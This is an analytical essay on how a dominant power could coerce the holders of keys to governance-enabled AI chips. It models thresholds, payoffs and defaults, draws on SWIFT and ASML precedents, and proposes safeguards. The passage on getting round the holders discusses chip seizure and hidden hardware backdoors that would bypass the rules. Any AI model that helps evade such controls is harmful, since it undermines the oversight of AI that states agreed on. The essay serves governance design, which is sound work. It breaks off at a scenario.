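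The number of holders a dominant power must coerce to force an approval, plus the number it must coerce to block one, depends on who holds the shares. An extra independent holder raises this total by one, and moving an existing share to the dominant power lowers it by two. If the United States held three of the seven shares, the total would fall to two. With a threshold of five, for example, it would need to coerce two others to force an approval and none to block one. If either number is negative, the power needs no help and the total no longer applies. Major states would probably ask for such an advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect each to insist on enough votes to block new rules, because the others might otherwise agree on a rule that slowed down the type of chip it mainly uses.

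These counts are the worst case for the coercer, since some holders may agree with it. If two of the six others would sign willingly, forcing an approval at 5-of-7 requires coercing only two more. The number of holders it must coerce therefore varies from decision to decision.

The threshold can also depend on the decision. *Part II* of the flexHEG reports (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that replacing the whole ruleset might require a large majority, while adjusting a number within a set range might require a smaller one. A coercer would look for the easiest decision that achieved its aim. If the permitted range were wide, lowering a cap on computation could do as much harm as writing a new rule.

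Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the rules for later updates, including who may sign them and how many signatures are needed. A dominant power might then need to force an approval only once. It could use that approval to reduce the number of signatures needed or remove an opponent's key, and would need less coercion afterwards, or none.

### One holder's choice

The counts do not show which holders would give in. A simple model is that a holder complies if

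pL + B > C

where p is the chance that the dominant power carries out its threat if the holder refuses, L is what the holder would then lose, B is any reward for complying, and C is what complying costs the holder. An exemption from export controls counts towards B only if it leaves the country better off than before the threat. C includes political costs, such as a government's embarrassment in parliament, as well as the harm from the decision itself.

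Suppose six holders would lose 4, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 30, respectively, by complying. Each would lose 20 if punished, and the dominant power offers no rewards. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that a holder loses as much by signing as by withholding.

If p is 0.5, the expected loss from refusing is 10, so the three holders who would lose least by complying do so. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the dominant power needs two compliant holders to force a block and four to force an approval, so with three it can force only a block. If p rises to 0.8, the expected loss is 16 and five holders comply, which is enough to force either result.

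The same six holders give a different minimum for p at each threshold:

| Threshold | p needed for a forced approval | p needed for a forced block |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | Above 0.45 | Above 0.45 |
| 5-of-7 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.3 |
| 6-of-7 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.2 |
| 7-of-7 | Threats alone cannot succeed | No threat needed |

The holder with a cost of 30 would refuse even if punishment were certain. Its refusal protects the others only at 7-of-7, where the coercer needs every signature. At any lower threshold, the coercer can ignore it and pressure weaker holders instead.

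A small reward can make up for an insufficient threat. At 5-of-7 with p at 0.5, the power needs one more holder for an approval. The next holder has a cost of 12 and an expected loss of 10, so any reward above 2 wins it over. Without the threat, the reward would have to exceed 12.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella reached the same conclusion with a very similar model in *Plata o Plomo?* (2006). The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. In the model, an official gives in when the bribe and the threatened punishment together at least equal what the official would lose by giving in, and groups that can threaten officials pay them smaller bribes. The coercer has to pay a bribe when the official agrees but has to carry out a punishment only when the official refuses, so a threat that everyone believes costs the coercer very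 little money.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality treats p as fixed, as if the dominant power could punish six holders as easily as one. In practice, punishment also hurts the dominant power. It loses sales, and *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that other countries respond to coercion by becoming less dependent on the country that uses it.

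Suppose the power can punish only one of the holders that refuse, and picks it at random. If all six refuse, each has a one-in-six chance of losing 20, which is an expected loss of about 3.3. Even the weakest holder, which would lose 4 by complying, does better by refusing, so nobody complies.

Suppose the dominant power can punish two holders. If all six refuse, each has an expected loss of about 6.7, so the holders with costs of 4 and 6 give in whatever the others do. That leaves at most four to share the risk, which raises the expected loss to at least 10, so the holder with a cost of 9 also gives in. With three left, the expected loss is 13.3, and the holder with a cost of 12 gives in. With two left, it is 20, and the holder with a cost of 15 gives in. Five of the six therefore comply, provided that they know one another's costs and can follow this reasoning.

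The power could get the same result with a single punishment by announcing an ordered list of holders and promising to punish the first one that refused. The first holder would be certain to lose 20 by refusing, so it would comply. The second would then face the same choice, and so on down the list. The holder that would lose 30 by complying would have to come last, because it would refuse and punishing it would use up the single punishment. A few believable punishments, aimed at the weakest holders first, might therefore be enough to coerce a much larger group.

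Holders may also consider whether their own signature would change the outcome. If a rule is going to pass anyway, a holder who signs it suffers only the embarrassment. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows how a vote buyer can exploit this. In its example, a proposal that all three members dislike passes if two of them vote for it. Only the member knows how strong their dislike is, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning.

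Bribing only two of the three members costs 2 in total, because each knows that the proposal needs both their votes and might dislike it by as much as 1. Bribing all three costs only slightly more than 8/9. Suppose each member votes yes if their dislike is below some cutoff v. A member's vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v). A member at the cutoff therefore expects to lose v × 2v(1 − v) by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, so offering each member a bribe just above 8/27 wins all three votes.

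Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest way to buy a committee's approval is to bribe at least about 50 percent more members than the vote requires, or all of them if the committee is too small for that. If members differ enough in how much they dislike the proposal, bribing everyone is cheapest for a committee of any size. To force an approval under a 5-of-7 rule, the dominant power needs four of the other six holders, and by their formula it would bribe at least five. They study bribes, but a threat to punish each holder that refuses should work in much the same way. In their model, a committee is most expensive to buy under a unanimity rule, because no member can assume that the proposal will pass without them.

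*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes an even cheaper method, in which the outsider promises a large sum to any member whose vote turns out to be decisive and a trivial sum to the rest. Everyone votes yes, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider pays only the trivial sums. A dominant power could similarly threaten a crippling penalty only for a holder whose refusal defeated its proposal. It would have to know who had signed, and the method would fail if every holder had to sign, because each signature would be decisive once the others had agreed.

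A holder that gives in may face further demands. If rulesets expired every three months, each expiry would give the dominant power an occasion to make one. Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) uses a similar worry to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. Giving in damages a state's reputation for standing firm, so the coercer has to ask for less or offer something in return, and powerful states may misjudge how much they need to concede.

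If each holder in the worked example expects that giving in once will bring one more equally costly demand, their costs of complying double to 8, 12, 18, 24, 30 and 60. With p at 0.5, only one holder then complies, which is too few even to force a block at 5-of-7. With p at 0.8, two comply, which is enough to force a block but not an approval.

A holder may also expect punishment even if it obeys. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, thinks this is a common reason why coercion by strong states succeeds only about a third of the time. A state's promises of restraint become less believable as its threats become more believable. If r is the chance of punishment despite compliance, the condition becomes (p − r)L + B > C. With p at 0.8 and r at 0.3, (p − r)L is only 10 and three holders comply, the same number as when p was 0.5.

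The model also treats each holder as a single decision-maker. But a dominant power can press either a government or a firm under its jurisdiction, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out in a separate paper, with exports of lithography machines as their example. If a government with a cost of 30 relied on a contractor with a cost of 5 to run its signing device, the coercer would probably start with the contractor.

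Finally, one threat may reach every holder at once. A law like the MATCH Act would raise p on the same day for all the allies it covered. In the example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 adds two compliant holders at the same time, which turns a failed approval at 5-of-7 into a successful one. If the holders all need the same country's chips and banks, adding more of them therefore helps less than one would expect from the counts. However, a shared threat also gives them a reason to resist together.

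### What happens when nobody signs

The damage from a forced block depends on what chips do by default when no new signature arrives. The block shuts chips down if they need a new signature to keep running, but only prevents the rules from changing if they continue under the old ones.

If each chip needed a new licence every three months and the renewal dates were spread evenly, a third of the chips would stop within one month of a complete block, and all of them within three. If a ruleset had a single expiry date, every chip using it would stop on the same day. Shorter licences would bring new rules into force sooner, as Petrie and Aarne note, but would also leave holders less time to resist a block or negotiate an end to it.

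The dominant power might threaten a shutdown only to win concessions. A general shutdown would also stop its own chips, so if it had more of them than anyone else, others might doubt that it would carry out the threat. Aarne and Petrie see the greatest danger in a state that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. Such a state could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Licences for individual chips would also make the threat more believable, because the power could try to block renewals for one country while its own chips kept running.

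If chips keep running under the old rules, blocking a change helps whoever prefers those rules. Letting the chips run is safer for their owners but can still be dangerous. Advances in AI might make a rule written a year earlier inadequate, or somebody might discover a flaw in the software that enforces it. A state that knew how to exploit the flaw could block the repair and become the only one not bound by the rules.

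This default weakens forced approvals too. If owners can keep the old ruleset indefinitely, they can decline to install any new one, whether the dominant power forced it through or every holder freely supported it. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider voluntary updates sufficient for proving how someone has used a chip, but not for enforcing new rules.

Aarne and Petrie's basic design, in which fewer approvers can extend an old ruleset than must sign a new one, lies between these defaults. With seven approvers, one of them the dominant power, the extension rule determines how many others it must coerce:

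| What keeps chips running after a ruleset's expiry date | Others to coerce to shut chips down | Others to coerce to prolong the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only a ruleset signed by all seven | 0 | 6 |
| An extension signed by any four | 3 | 3 |
| An extension signed by any one | 6 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the rules never expire | The keys cannot do this | 0 |

Letting any one approver extend the rules gives the best protection against a shutdown. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could publicly sign a new, stricter ruleset while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a small group it offers little protection against a shutdown. If the dominant power is one of three approvers, it could stop an extension by coercing just one of the other two.

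Some people might want chips to stop whenever the approvers disagree. Aarne and Petrie consider the argument that AI development affects everyone so deeply that it should continue only with every major party's consent. They suggest limiting this veto to chips used for research and development, while chips that run existing AI systems would fall back on the baseline ruleset of computations that are always permitted. A coerced veto would then halt new development without switching off the AI systems that hospitals or power grids rely on.

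A generous baseline would leave the keys with little power to enforce anything, while a strict one would be almost as bad for chip owners as a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne add that if nobody could revoke the baseline, nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. They also expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG, so the first chips might have to either stop or carry on under the old rules.

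## Which parts of the precedents apply to AI chip keys

The number of holders a dominant power must coerce matters only if it can coerce each of them. SWIFT, the Netherlands and Japan gave way under particular conditions, and anyone who expects key holders to do the same is assuming that those conditions would apply to them too:

- The dominant power can seriously harm every holder whose signature it needs.
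- Threatening that harm costs the dominant power little.
- The holders can comply without giving up a vital interest.
- The dominant power can check whether they have complied.
- The holders cannot organise a joint defence.

Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* comes close to making this comparison by applying Farrell and Newman's theory to the remote shutdown of AI chips. It argues that such a feature would transfer enormous power to the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. But the essay considers a switch that the United States alone would control, so any claim about how several key holders would behave is still an inference from the precedents and from who controls AI chips today.

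### Who has the chips and who makes them

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Most other countries have very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs.

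Production is spread across more countries, but a few companies dominate each stage. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI notes that analysts often put TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking capacity at about 90 percent. A small group of South Korean and American companies supplies the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

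### Can the dominant power hurt every holder?

The United States could threaten SWIFT because its owners needed dollars, and ASML because it needed American technology. It could also threaten many key holders with the loss of AI chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the chip shortage has given the United States greater leverage. A country that wanted to design its own chips would have trouble getting them made, because four American companies used over 90 percent of the supply of advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

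Some states have already accepted conditions in return for access to American AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates and lists limits on technology cooperation with China among the conditions the United States might set.

Other key holders could retaliate against the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers how allies might persuade the United States to share control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries that supply the chip industry could threaten to stop selling the United States chips or lithography machines, or to sell them to China instead. These threats have some force because the United States still depends heavily on Asian factories for chips, memory and packaging.

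That dependence may shrink, because TSMC said in July 2026 that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States, on top of the $165 billion it had already committed (Fortune, 2026). Taiwan, the most important supplier, might not have a key, because Forethought leaves it out of the proposed founding members to make China more likely to join.

China would be much harder to threaten than most American allies. American export controls already deny it the best AI chips, so the United States has less left to withhold. China still has reason to want foreign technology, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But in 2025 China answered American pressure by restricting rare-earth exports, and the United States made concessions. If China held a key and every holder had to sign a new rule, the United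 States probably could not force China to sign.

Today's chokepoints grew out of market logic, and governments weaponized them only later (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026). The founders of a key scheme could make coercion harder from the start through their choice of holders. But the United States would have a say in that choice, and Forethought does not propose China as a founding member because it presumes the United States would refuse. A group of only American allies would be easier to set up but also easier to coerce.

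SWIFT and ASML also risked losing American business if they refused the United States, though complying lost them business in Iran or China. A key holder would earn nothing from its signatures, so the dominant power would have to threaten something unrelated to the keys, such as the trade or chip supply of the holder's country. That might make the threat harder to pass off as ordinary regulation.

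### What a threat costs the power that makes it

The United States lost little by threatening SWIFT, because SWIFT gave in and Washington never had to impose the sanctions. It might also lose little at the moment by threatening to withhold AI chips, because while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers the ones a disobedient country would have bought.

The greater harm to the United States would come later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly designed chip security mandates could erode the trust on which American dominance of the industry depends, and using keys to coerce allies would probably damage trust more than tracking chips does. Kellerman expects American leverage to disappear if China develops good alternatives to Nvidia's chips. But Huawei's output is so small that most buyers don't have another supplier yet, and a government that wants quick results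 may not worry about customers it could lose in five years.

Coercing the holders of AI chip keys would carry a risk that was missing from the SWIFT and ASML cases. If the United States joined a key scheme to limit China's AI, it would lose those limits if its coercion led China to leave. It would therefore have more reason for restraint in a scheme that bound its rivals than in one that bound only its allies.

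### What a holder gives up by complying

The United States asked SWIFT and ASML to withhold services or products from a third party, and neither company risked its survival by agreeing. If the United States asked Japan to refuse licences for chips in China, that would be the same kind of request, so the precedents would be a fair guide to what Japan might do.

The United States might instead ask Japan to approve a higher cap on the computation used to train American models. That cap would exist partly to protect Japan. Aarne and Petrie discuss such caps as a way to prevent one state from getting too far ahead, because a country with better AI could use it to improve its AI even faster, until nobody could catch up. If Japan agreed to raise the cap, it might become less able to refuse later demands.

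| Demand | Closest precedent | What the holder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse licences for a third country's chips | SWIFT and Iran, ASML and China | Trade and good relations with that country |
| Block a new limit on the dominant power | None | Protection it hoped to gain |
| Lift an existing limit on the dominant power | None | Protection it already has |

Belgium's dispute with its EU partners over frozen Russian assets is a better guide to the last two demands, because Belgium feared that agreeing might ruin the country. Forethought similarly argues that governments' past behaviour might be a poor guide to what they would do if they thought AGI was close, because they would fear losing all power to whoever built it first.

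Even so, some holders might agree to lift a cap. An ally that American troops protect may worry more about China's AI than about America's. Another government may not believe that AI will become so powerful. The United States could also ask for small changes. If each three-month ruleset raised the cap by 25 percent, the cap would be about six times as high after two years, but each increase might seem too small to justify a confrontation.

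### Checking and reversing a decision

A dominant power could check a key holder's compliance more easily than the United States could check its allies' export controls, because a key holder could not hide a missing signature. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes a failure of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. In 1987 American analysts noticed unusually advanced propeller designs on Soviet submarines. Investigators then found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery.

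The dominant power could also obtain compliance faster. Japan and the Netherlands took months to match the American export controls. A key holder could sign within minutes of a phone call, before its parliament or allies knew about the threat, unless its laws required a slower procedure.

A forced approval might also be hard to reverse. A key holder could end a forced block by signing later, much as SWIFT reconnected many Iranian banks in 2016. But Aarne and Petrie generally assume that chips could not go back to an older ruleset. Restoring a cap after a forced approval would then take a new ruleset with all the required signatures, and the dominant power could withhold its signature. Any model trained in the meantime would still exist.

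The holder would have far more trouble checking what the dominant power did in return. If the United States promised to use a higher cap only for medical research, for example, the holder would mostly have to trust that promise for now. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

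### Could the holders defend one another?

The EU could not protect SWIFT in 2018, and Japan has left the Netherlands to lead the public fight against the MATCH Act. Key holders might do better, because they would be a small group with an existing forum, and some would control things the United States needs. Forethought suggests that a few democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to increase their bargaining power. It names the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the chip supply chain.

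Political alliances could weaken such a defence. *Digital Disintegration* describes states forming "techno-blocs", coalitions that coordinate control over important AI inputs and exclude outsiders. Within an American bloc, Japan might sign what Washington wanted without being threatened.

Japan and China probably wouldn't promise to help each other, but they might not need to. If each refused to sign for its own reasons, the dominant power would still be two signatures short. A group that included rivals would therefore be good at preventing forced approvals, even though it would be bad at organising a defence.

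### Ways round the holders

A dominant power might not need the holders' signatures if it could free its own chips from the rules. Most AI chips are in the United States, so the US government could send officials to take over the data centres. In the flexHEG design, however, the chips would keep enforcing their ruleset after a seizure. According to Petrie and colleagues, opening the enclosure around a chip would erase the chip's secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. Seizure would help only if the government could also defeat that protection, or if many of the chips lacked it.

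Forethought would place half of its project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, in case the United States seized the data centres after creating AGI. A kill switch in an American building would work only if another member's leader could use it before American officials disconnected it.

Control over chip design offers a more secret route, because an American designer could leave a hidden flaw, or backdoor, that let the government bypass the rules. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they warn that flaws in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to spot. The United States could then secretly bypass other holders' vetoes while appearing to respect them. If the other holders found out, they would probably abandon the scheme.

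The dominant power could also leave openly, by making new chips without the mechanism. The exit would be gradual, but the industry is growing so fast that other states might have little time to react. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5 times a year. At that rate, chips sold in the most recent year account for 60 percent (1 − 1/2.5) of all computing power sold so far. If American purchases grew at the same pace and every new chip lacked the mechanism, most American computing power would be outside the scheme within a year.

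Other countries could slow this exit by refusing to supply chips or machines, since no state has a complete supply chain for advanced chips. They could also respond by dropping their own limits. Aarne and Petrie model the choice as a race between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to leave would otherwise win, leaving pays when

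W(1 − d)q > 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, a state should leave only if q is above 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think such good odds are unlikely if the other side can detect a violation quickly. But they model the two states as equals. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it might rate its chances above 74 percent even if China responded at once.

These options would make coercion unnecessary if the dominant power wanted only to free itself from the rules. It would still need the key holders' signatures to impose rules on other countries' chips, or to persuade China to keep a limit that the United States had abandoned. The best outcome for a dominant power might be to force the key holders to relax the rules for its own chips while everyone else remained bound.

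The United States' ability to leave the agreement would also strengthen its threats. Without mentioning sanctions, it could tell the other holders that the agreement would collapse unless they signed. A holder that depended on the agreement for its safety might fear its collapse more than losing some trade.

### Is a coercible veto worth having?

Sceptics could fairly say that a minority key gives its holder power in name only. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to build into the AI, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, the United States would need five others to approve a major decision but could block one by itself. Forethought defends this imbalance by arguing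 that real influence over a few important decisions would bring most of the benefits, and that the United States would be more likely to accept this arrangement.

A minority holder may lack independence even if nobody threatens it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* observes that a state can have formal authority over AI systems without the technical ability to verify them. If a key holder had no experts who could judge whether a new training run was dangerous, it would probably follow American advice.

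Still, a dominant power has to do more when someone else holds a veto. It must make a threat, wait for an answer and risk the threat becoming public. The MATCH Act gave the Netherlands months to lobby Congress, and published court minutes exposed American pressure over Nexperia. But other private threats might never become public.

Delay could matter more with AI than it did with lithography machines. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable when AI is improving very quickly. If a key holder vetoed a dangerous training run and gave in after three months, the delay might allow time for more safety tests. The same delay could be harmful if it held up an urgent security repair.

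A veto whose holder can be coerced is most useful for rare, high-stakes decisions, where a threat would attract attention and the holder would have strong reasons to resist. It is much less useful for routine renewals, because the dominant power could apply a little pressure each time and few people would notice.

### Pressure to keep agreed limits

Coercion could also make AI safer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only states complying with international safety rules should be able to import the most advanced AI chips. This would give states a reason to comply even if they disliked the rules. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues expect states to ignore rules that nobody enforces, so their plan for halting dangerous training runs in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies on export controls and chip licences.

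The same reasoning would justify some pressure on key holders. If one state found a flaw that freed its own chips from a cap and then refused to sign the repair, most people would want the other states to threaten it. Aarne and Petrie likewise note that a supermajority's power over a single state could be desirable if that state was gaining too much power, and that a group able to withhold signatures might use that ability to demand safer AI.

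A dominant power can describe almost any demand as a safety measure. The United States gave security reasons for its chip controls, but a Dutch minister agreed that some US proposals might also have economic motives. Pressure is easier to defend if the holders agreed on the limit beforehand, if the limit also binds the state applying the pressure, and if the holders set the penalty before anyone broke the rule. Threatening a holder until it accepts a new limit fails the first test, even if the limit is a good one. It also takes away the holder's freedom to judge new rules, which is the reason for giving holders keys.

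### China as the coercer

China would have strong leverage over several likely key holders. Carmakers in Japan and Europe need its minerals, and Natalucci and Rebucci cite estimates that the United States is at least five years from meaningful independence in processing them. They add that this leverage does not directly affect the companies at the core of America's technological advantage. China also makes too few AI chips to threaten many countries with a cutoff.

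Using its minerals as leverage would carry risks for China, because Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supplies as the United States. But the 2025 restrictions worked within weeks, so China might accept those risks to influence an important decision.

Under a high threshold such as 5-of-7, China would probably find it easier to force a block than to force an approval. It could ask the other holders just to delay, and delaying would look less like taking sides than signing would. American allies would be reluctant to lift a limit on Chinese AI while they depended on the United States for their defence.

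China would also have fewer ways to get around the key holders. It has much less computing power on its territory to seize, and Huawei could not quickly replace foreign chips if China left the scheme. However, smuggled chips could help China evade the rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of the country's computing power at the end of 2025.

Japan or the Netherlands might face threats from both powers at once, as Japan did over chipmaking machines in 2024. If the threats were about equally serious, doing nothing might be safest. But if the chips needed regular license renewals to keep running, doing nothing would stop them, even if neither power wanted that.

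## Safeguards against coerced key use

The founders of a key scheme could make a dominant power's threats against the other holders slower to work and harder to hide, but they could not prevent them. Most of the possible safeguards are only proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one signer does not respond.

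Blockchain networks have groups that hold keys jointly and have tried several of the same safeguards. One such group is the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* gives the council 12 elected members and lets any nine of them change the network's software. Such councils mainly guard against software flaws and thieves, so they show that a safeguard can operate but not that it would withstand pressure from a government.

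### Who holds the keys

The founders could choose holders that depend on different powers, including rivals, so that one threat could not reach them all. *The Stages Framework* from L2BEAT, which rates networks such as Arbitrum, counts several signers from one organisation as one. A chip scheme could similarly count all the holders that one power could coerce as one.

No bloc of key holders should be large enough to approve or block a decision alone. Arbitrum's constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three of the 12 seats, because decisions need nine votes and four members can therefore block one. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three refusals block a decision, so each bloc could safely have at most two seats, and the scheme would need at least four blocs. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a bloc could have three seats, and three blocs would be enough. Few states can stand up to both the United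 States and China, so four independent blocs might be hard to find.

Rival holders are also more likely to disagree about changes that everyone needs. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver must agree to a new rule, the one most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for all. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start with only the United States and China on its governing council, so that the council could change the rules quickly. Smaller states would have no vote, so nobody would need to coerce them.

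### Different thresholds for different decisions

Besides requiring more signatures for larger changes, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, the founders could set different thresholds for loosening rules, tightening them and stopping chips in an emergency, although the flexHEG reports do not propose this. Suppose the dominant power holds one of seven shares:

| Decision | Threshold | Others to coerce to force it | Others to coerce to block it |
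|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen a rule | 6-of-7 | 5 | 1 |
| Tighten a rule | 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency stop | 2-of-7 | 1 | 5 |

With these thresholds, the dominant power would find it hard to force a looser rule or to block an emergency stop. But it could force a stop by coercing just one other holder, so stops would have to be temporary. Scroll, another Ethereum network, let a small group pause it indefinitely. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, Scroll then gave a minority of its security council the power to restart the network. L2BEAT would also accept a pause that expired automatically.

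The chips would have to recognise whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. That is easy if the change only raises or lowers a cap, but harder if it raises the cap and also bans a training method. Treating every mixed change as a loosening would be safest against coercion, but it would slow down many useful updates.

Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet" that would only let rules become more permissive. It would protect chip owners from abusive restrictions but would not prevent a forced loosening. A ratchet that only let rules become stricter would prevent any forced loosening, but then nobody could loosen a cap that turned out to be too strict.

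### Waiting periods

A delay between a key holder's signature and its effect would give a threatened holder's parliament, courts and allies time to respond. When Arbitrum's council approves a routine software change, users have more than 11 days to withdraw their money before it takes effect. L2BEAT gives its highest rating only to networks that give users at least 30 days to leave.

Chip owners could not leave as easily, so a delay would help them only if somebody could cancel the change. Letting any holder cancel it would give every holder a veto. A milder rule would let each signer withdraw its own signature, and the change would lapse if too few remained. The dominant power would then have to keep its threats believable for the whole delay.

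A waiting period before a new rule takes effect would be awkward to enforce on a chip with no internet connection. A coerced holder could backdate its signature, and the chip might never receive notice that a holder had withdrawn. The chip could instead measure the waiting period on its own clock, starting when it receives the proposed rule, and then require a second round of signatures.

The chip could generate a random number after the waiting period and require the second round of signatures to include it, so that a coercer could not collect both rounds on the first day. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses random numbers in a similar way to prevent the reuse of old licences. But the holders would need automated equipment to sign for so many chips, and nobody has tested such a system.

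### Public logs

A public log would make secret deals harder. Chips could reject any rule without proof that the log had recorded the request and signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest another check, in which each approver's signing device would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting updates.

Arbitrum's council publishes its emergency actions. On 21 April 2026 it froze about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, after a theft from the KelpDAO project. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) lists the transactions and explains how the council carried out the freeze. The announcement did not mention any request from the authorities, but one user replied that they seemed to have requested the freeze and asked whether such a request was necessary. A log for chip keys would have to cover requests and threats as well as signatures, and a frightened holder might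 leave the threats out.

Logs can also help a coercer. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that when an online vote uses a public ledger, a coercer can order someone not to vote and then check whether they obeyed. Some designers of voting systems therefore aim for coercion resistance, which *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) describes as letting voters disobey without the coercer being able to tell.

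Key holders could get some of this protection from a joint signature that hides who signed. If a 5-of-7 approval failed, the dominant power would know that at least three others had refused, but not which ones. However, citizens would not know how their own government had voted either.

### Protecting hardware and custodians

A state that kept its signing device at home would still want a backup in case of fire or war. SWIFT stored a full copy of its data abroad, but a state could avoid this by splitting its backup among several countries so that none could rebuild it alone. However, every extra site would need guards, and even the internet's root key is kept at only two sites, both in the United States.

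If a dominant power captured or intimidated a holder, the others might want to replace it. Nine members of Arbitrum's council can remove a colleague and appoint a successor. In a chip scheme, a dominant power could abuse this procedure to expel holders that resisted it. Suspending a holder without replacing it would be safer. If a 5-of-7 scheme suspended one holder and still required five signatures, forcing an approval would be no easier, but blocking an approval would take two refusals instead of three. States could replace individual custodians more freely, for example by naming deputies in advance.

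Custodians might also need legal immunity, so that courts could not punish them for signing or refusing to sign. In May 2026, creditors with American court judgments against North Korea and Iran obtained a freeze on stolen ether that Arbitrum had recovered, arguing that it was North Korean property because investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a federal judge later allowed Arbitrum's members to vote on transferring the money and shielded everyone who took part.

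That protection covered only one transfer, and the court could have refused to grant it. A treaty could give custodians immunity in advance, with an exception for bribery. This immunity would not protect them from a state outside the treaty or from banks that feared American sanctions. Judges of the International Criminal Court have immunity in its member states, but some still lost their credit cards after the United States sanctioned them.

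### A promise to respond together

To stop a dominant power from coercing them one at a time, the holders could promise to compensate any holder punished for its vote and to refuse the coercer's requests until the punishment ended. The closest existing arrangement is the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has apparently never been used.

In the earlier model, five of the six holders comply if the chance of punishment is 80 percent. If the others covered 80 percent of a punished holder's loss, its expected loss would fall from 16 to 3.2. Even the weakest holder would lose 4 by complying, so nobody would comply. If one holder were punished, each of the other five would pay 3.2 in compensation.

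The promise would be worth much less if the dominant power could punish all six holders, because nobody would be left to share the losses. The promise could also draw holders into quarrels that had little to do with AI, and a holder might blame an ordinary trade dispute on its vote to claim compensation.

### When signatures do not arrive

Safe defaults, such as extending the old rules or allowing a baseline of permitted uses, protect against forced blocks, and long licences also help. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for licensing AI agents, would let a device work without contacting the authority until its licence ran out.

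The holders could also sign spare renewals in advance and store them in several countries, for use only if normal renewals are blocked. This would give chip owners a few more months in a dispute, but anyone who stole the renewals could keep dangerous chips running. The holders would have to choose between protecting chips from a coerced shutdown and being able to shut them down quickly themselves.

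### A demand to loosen a training limit within a week

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, though members could change that limit later. Suppose seven states hold the keys to chips that enforce the limit, and the United States, which holds one share, privately demands an increase to 10²⁵ within a week.

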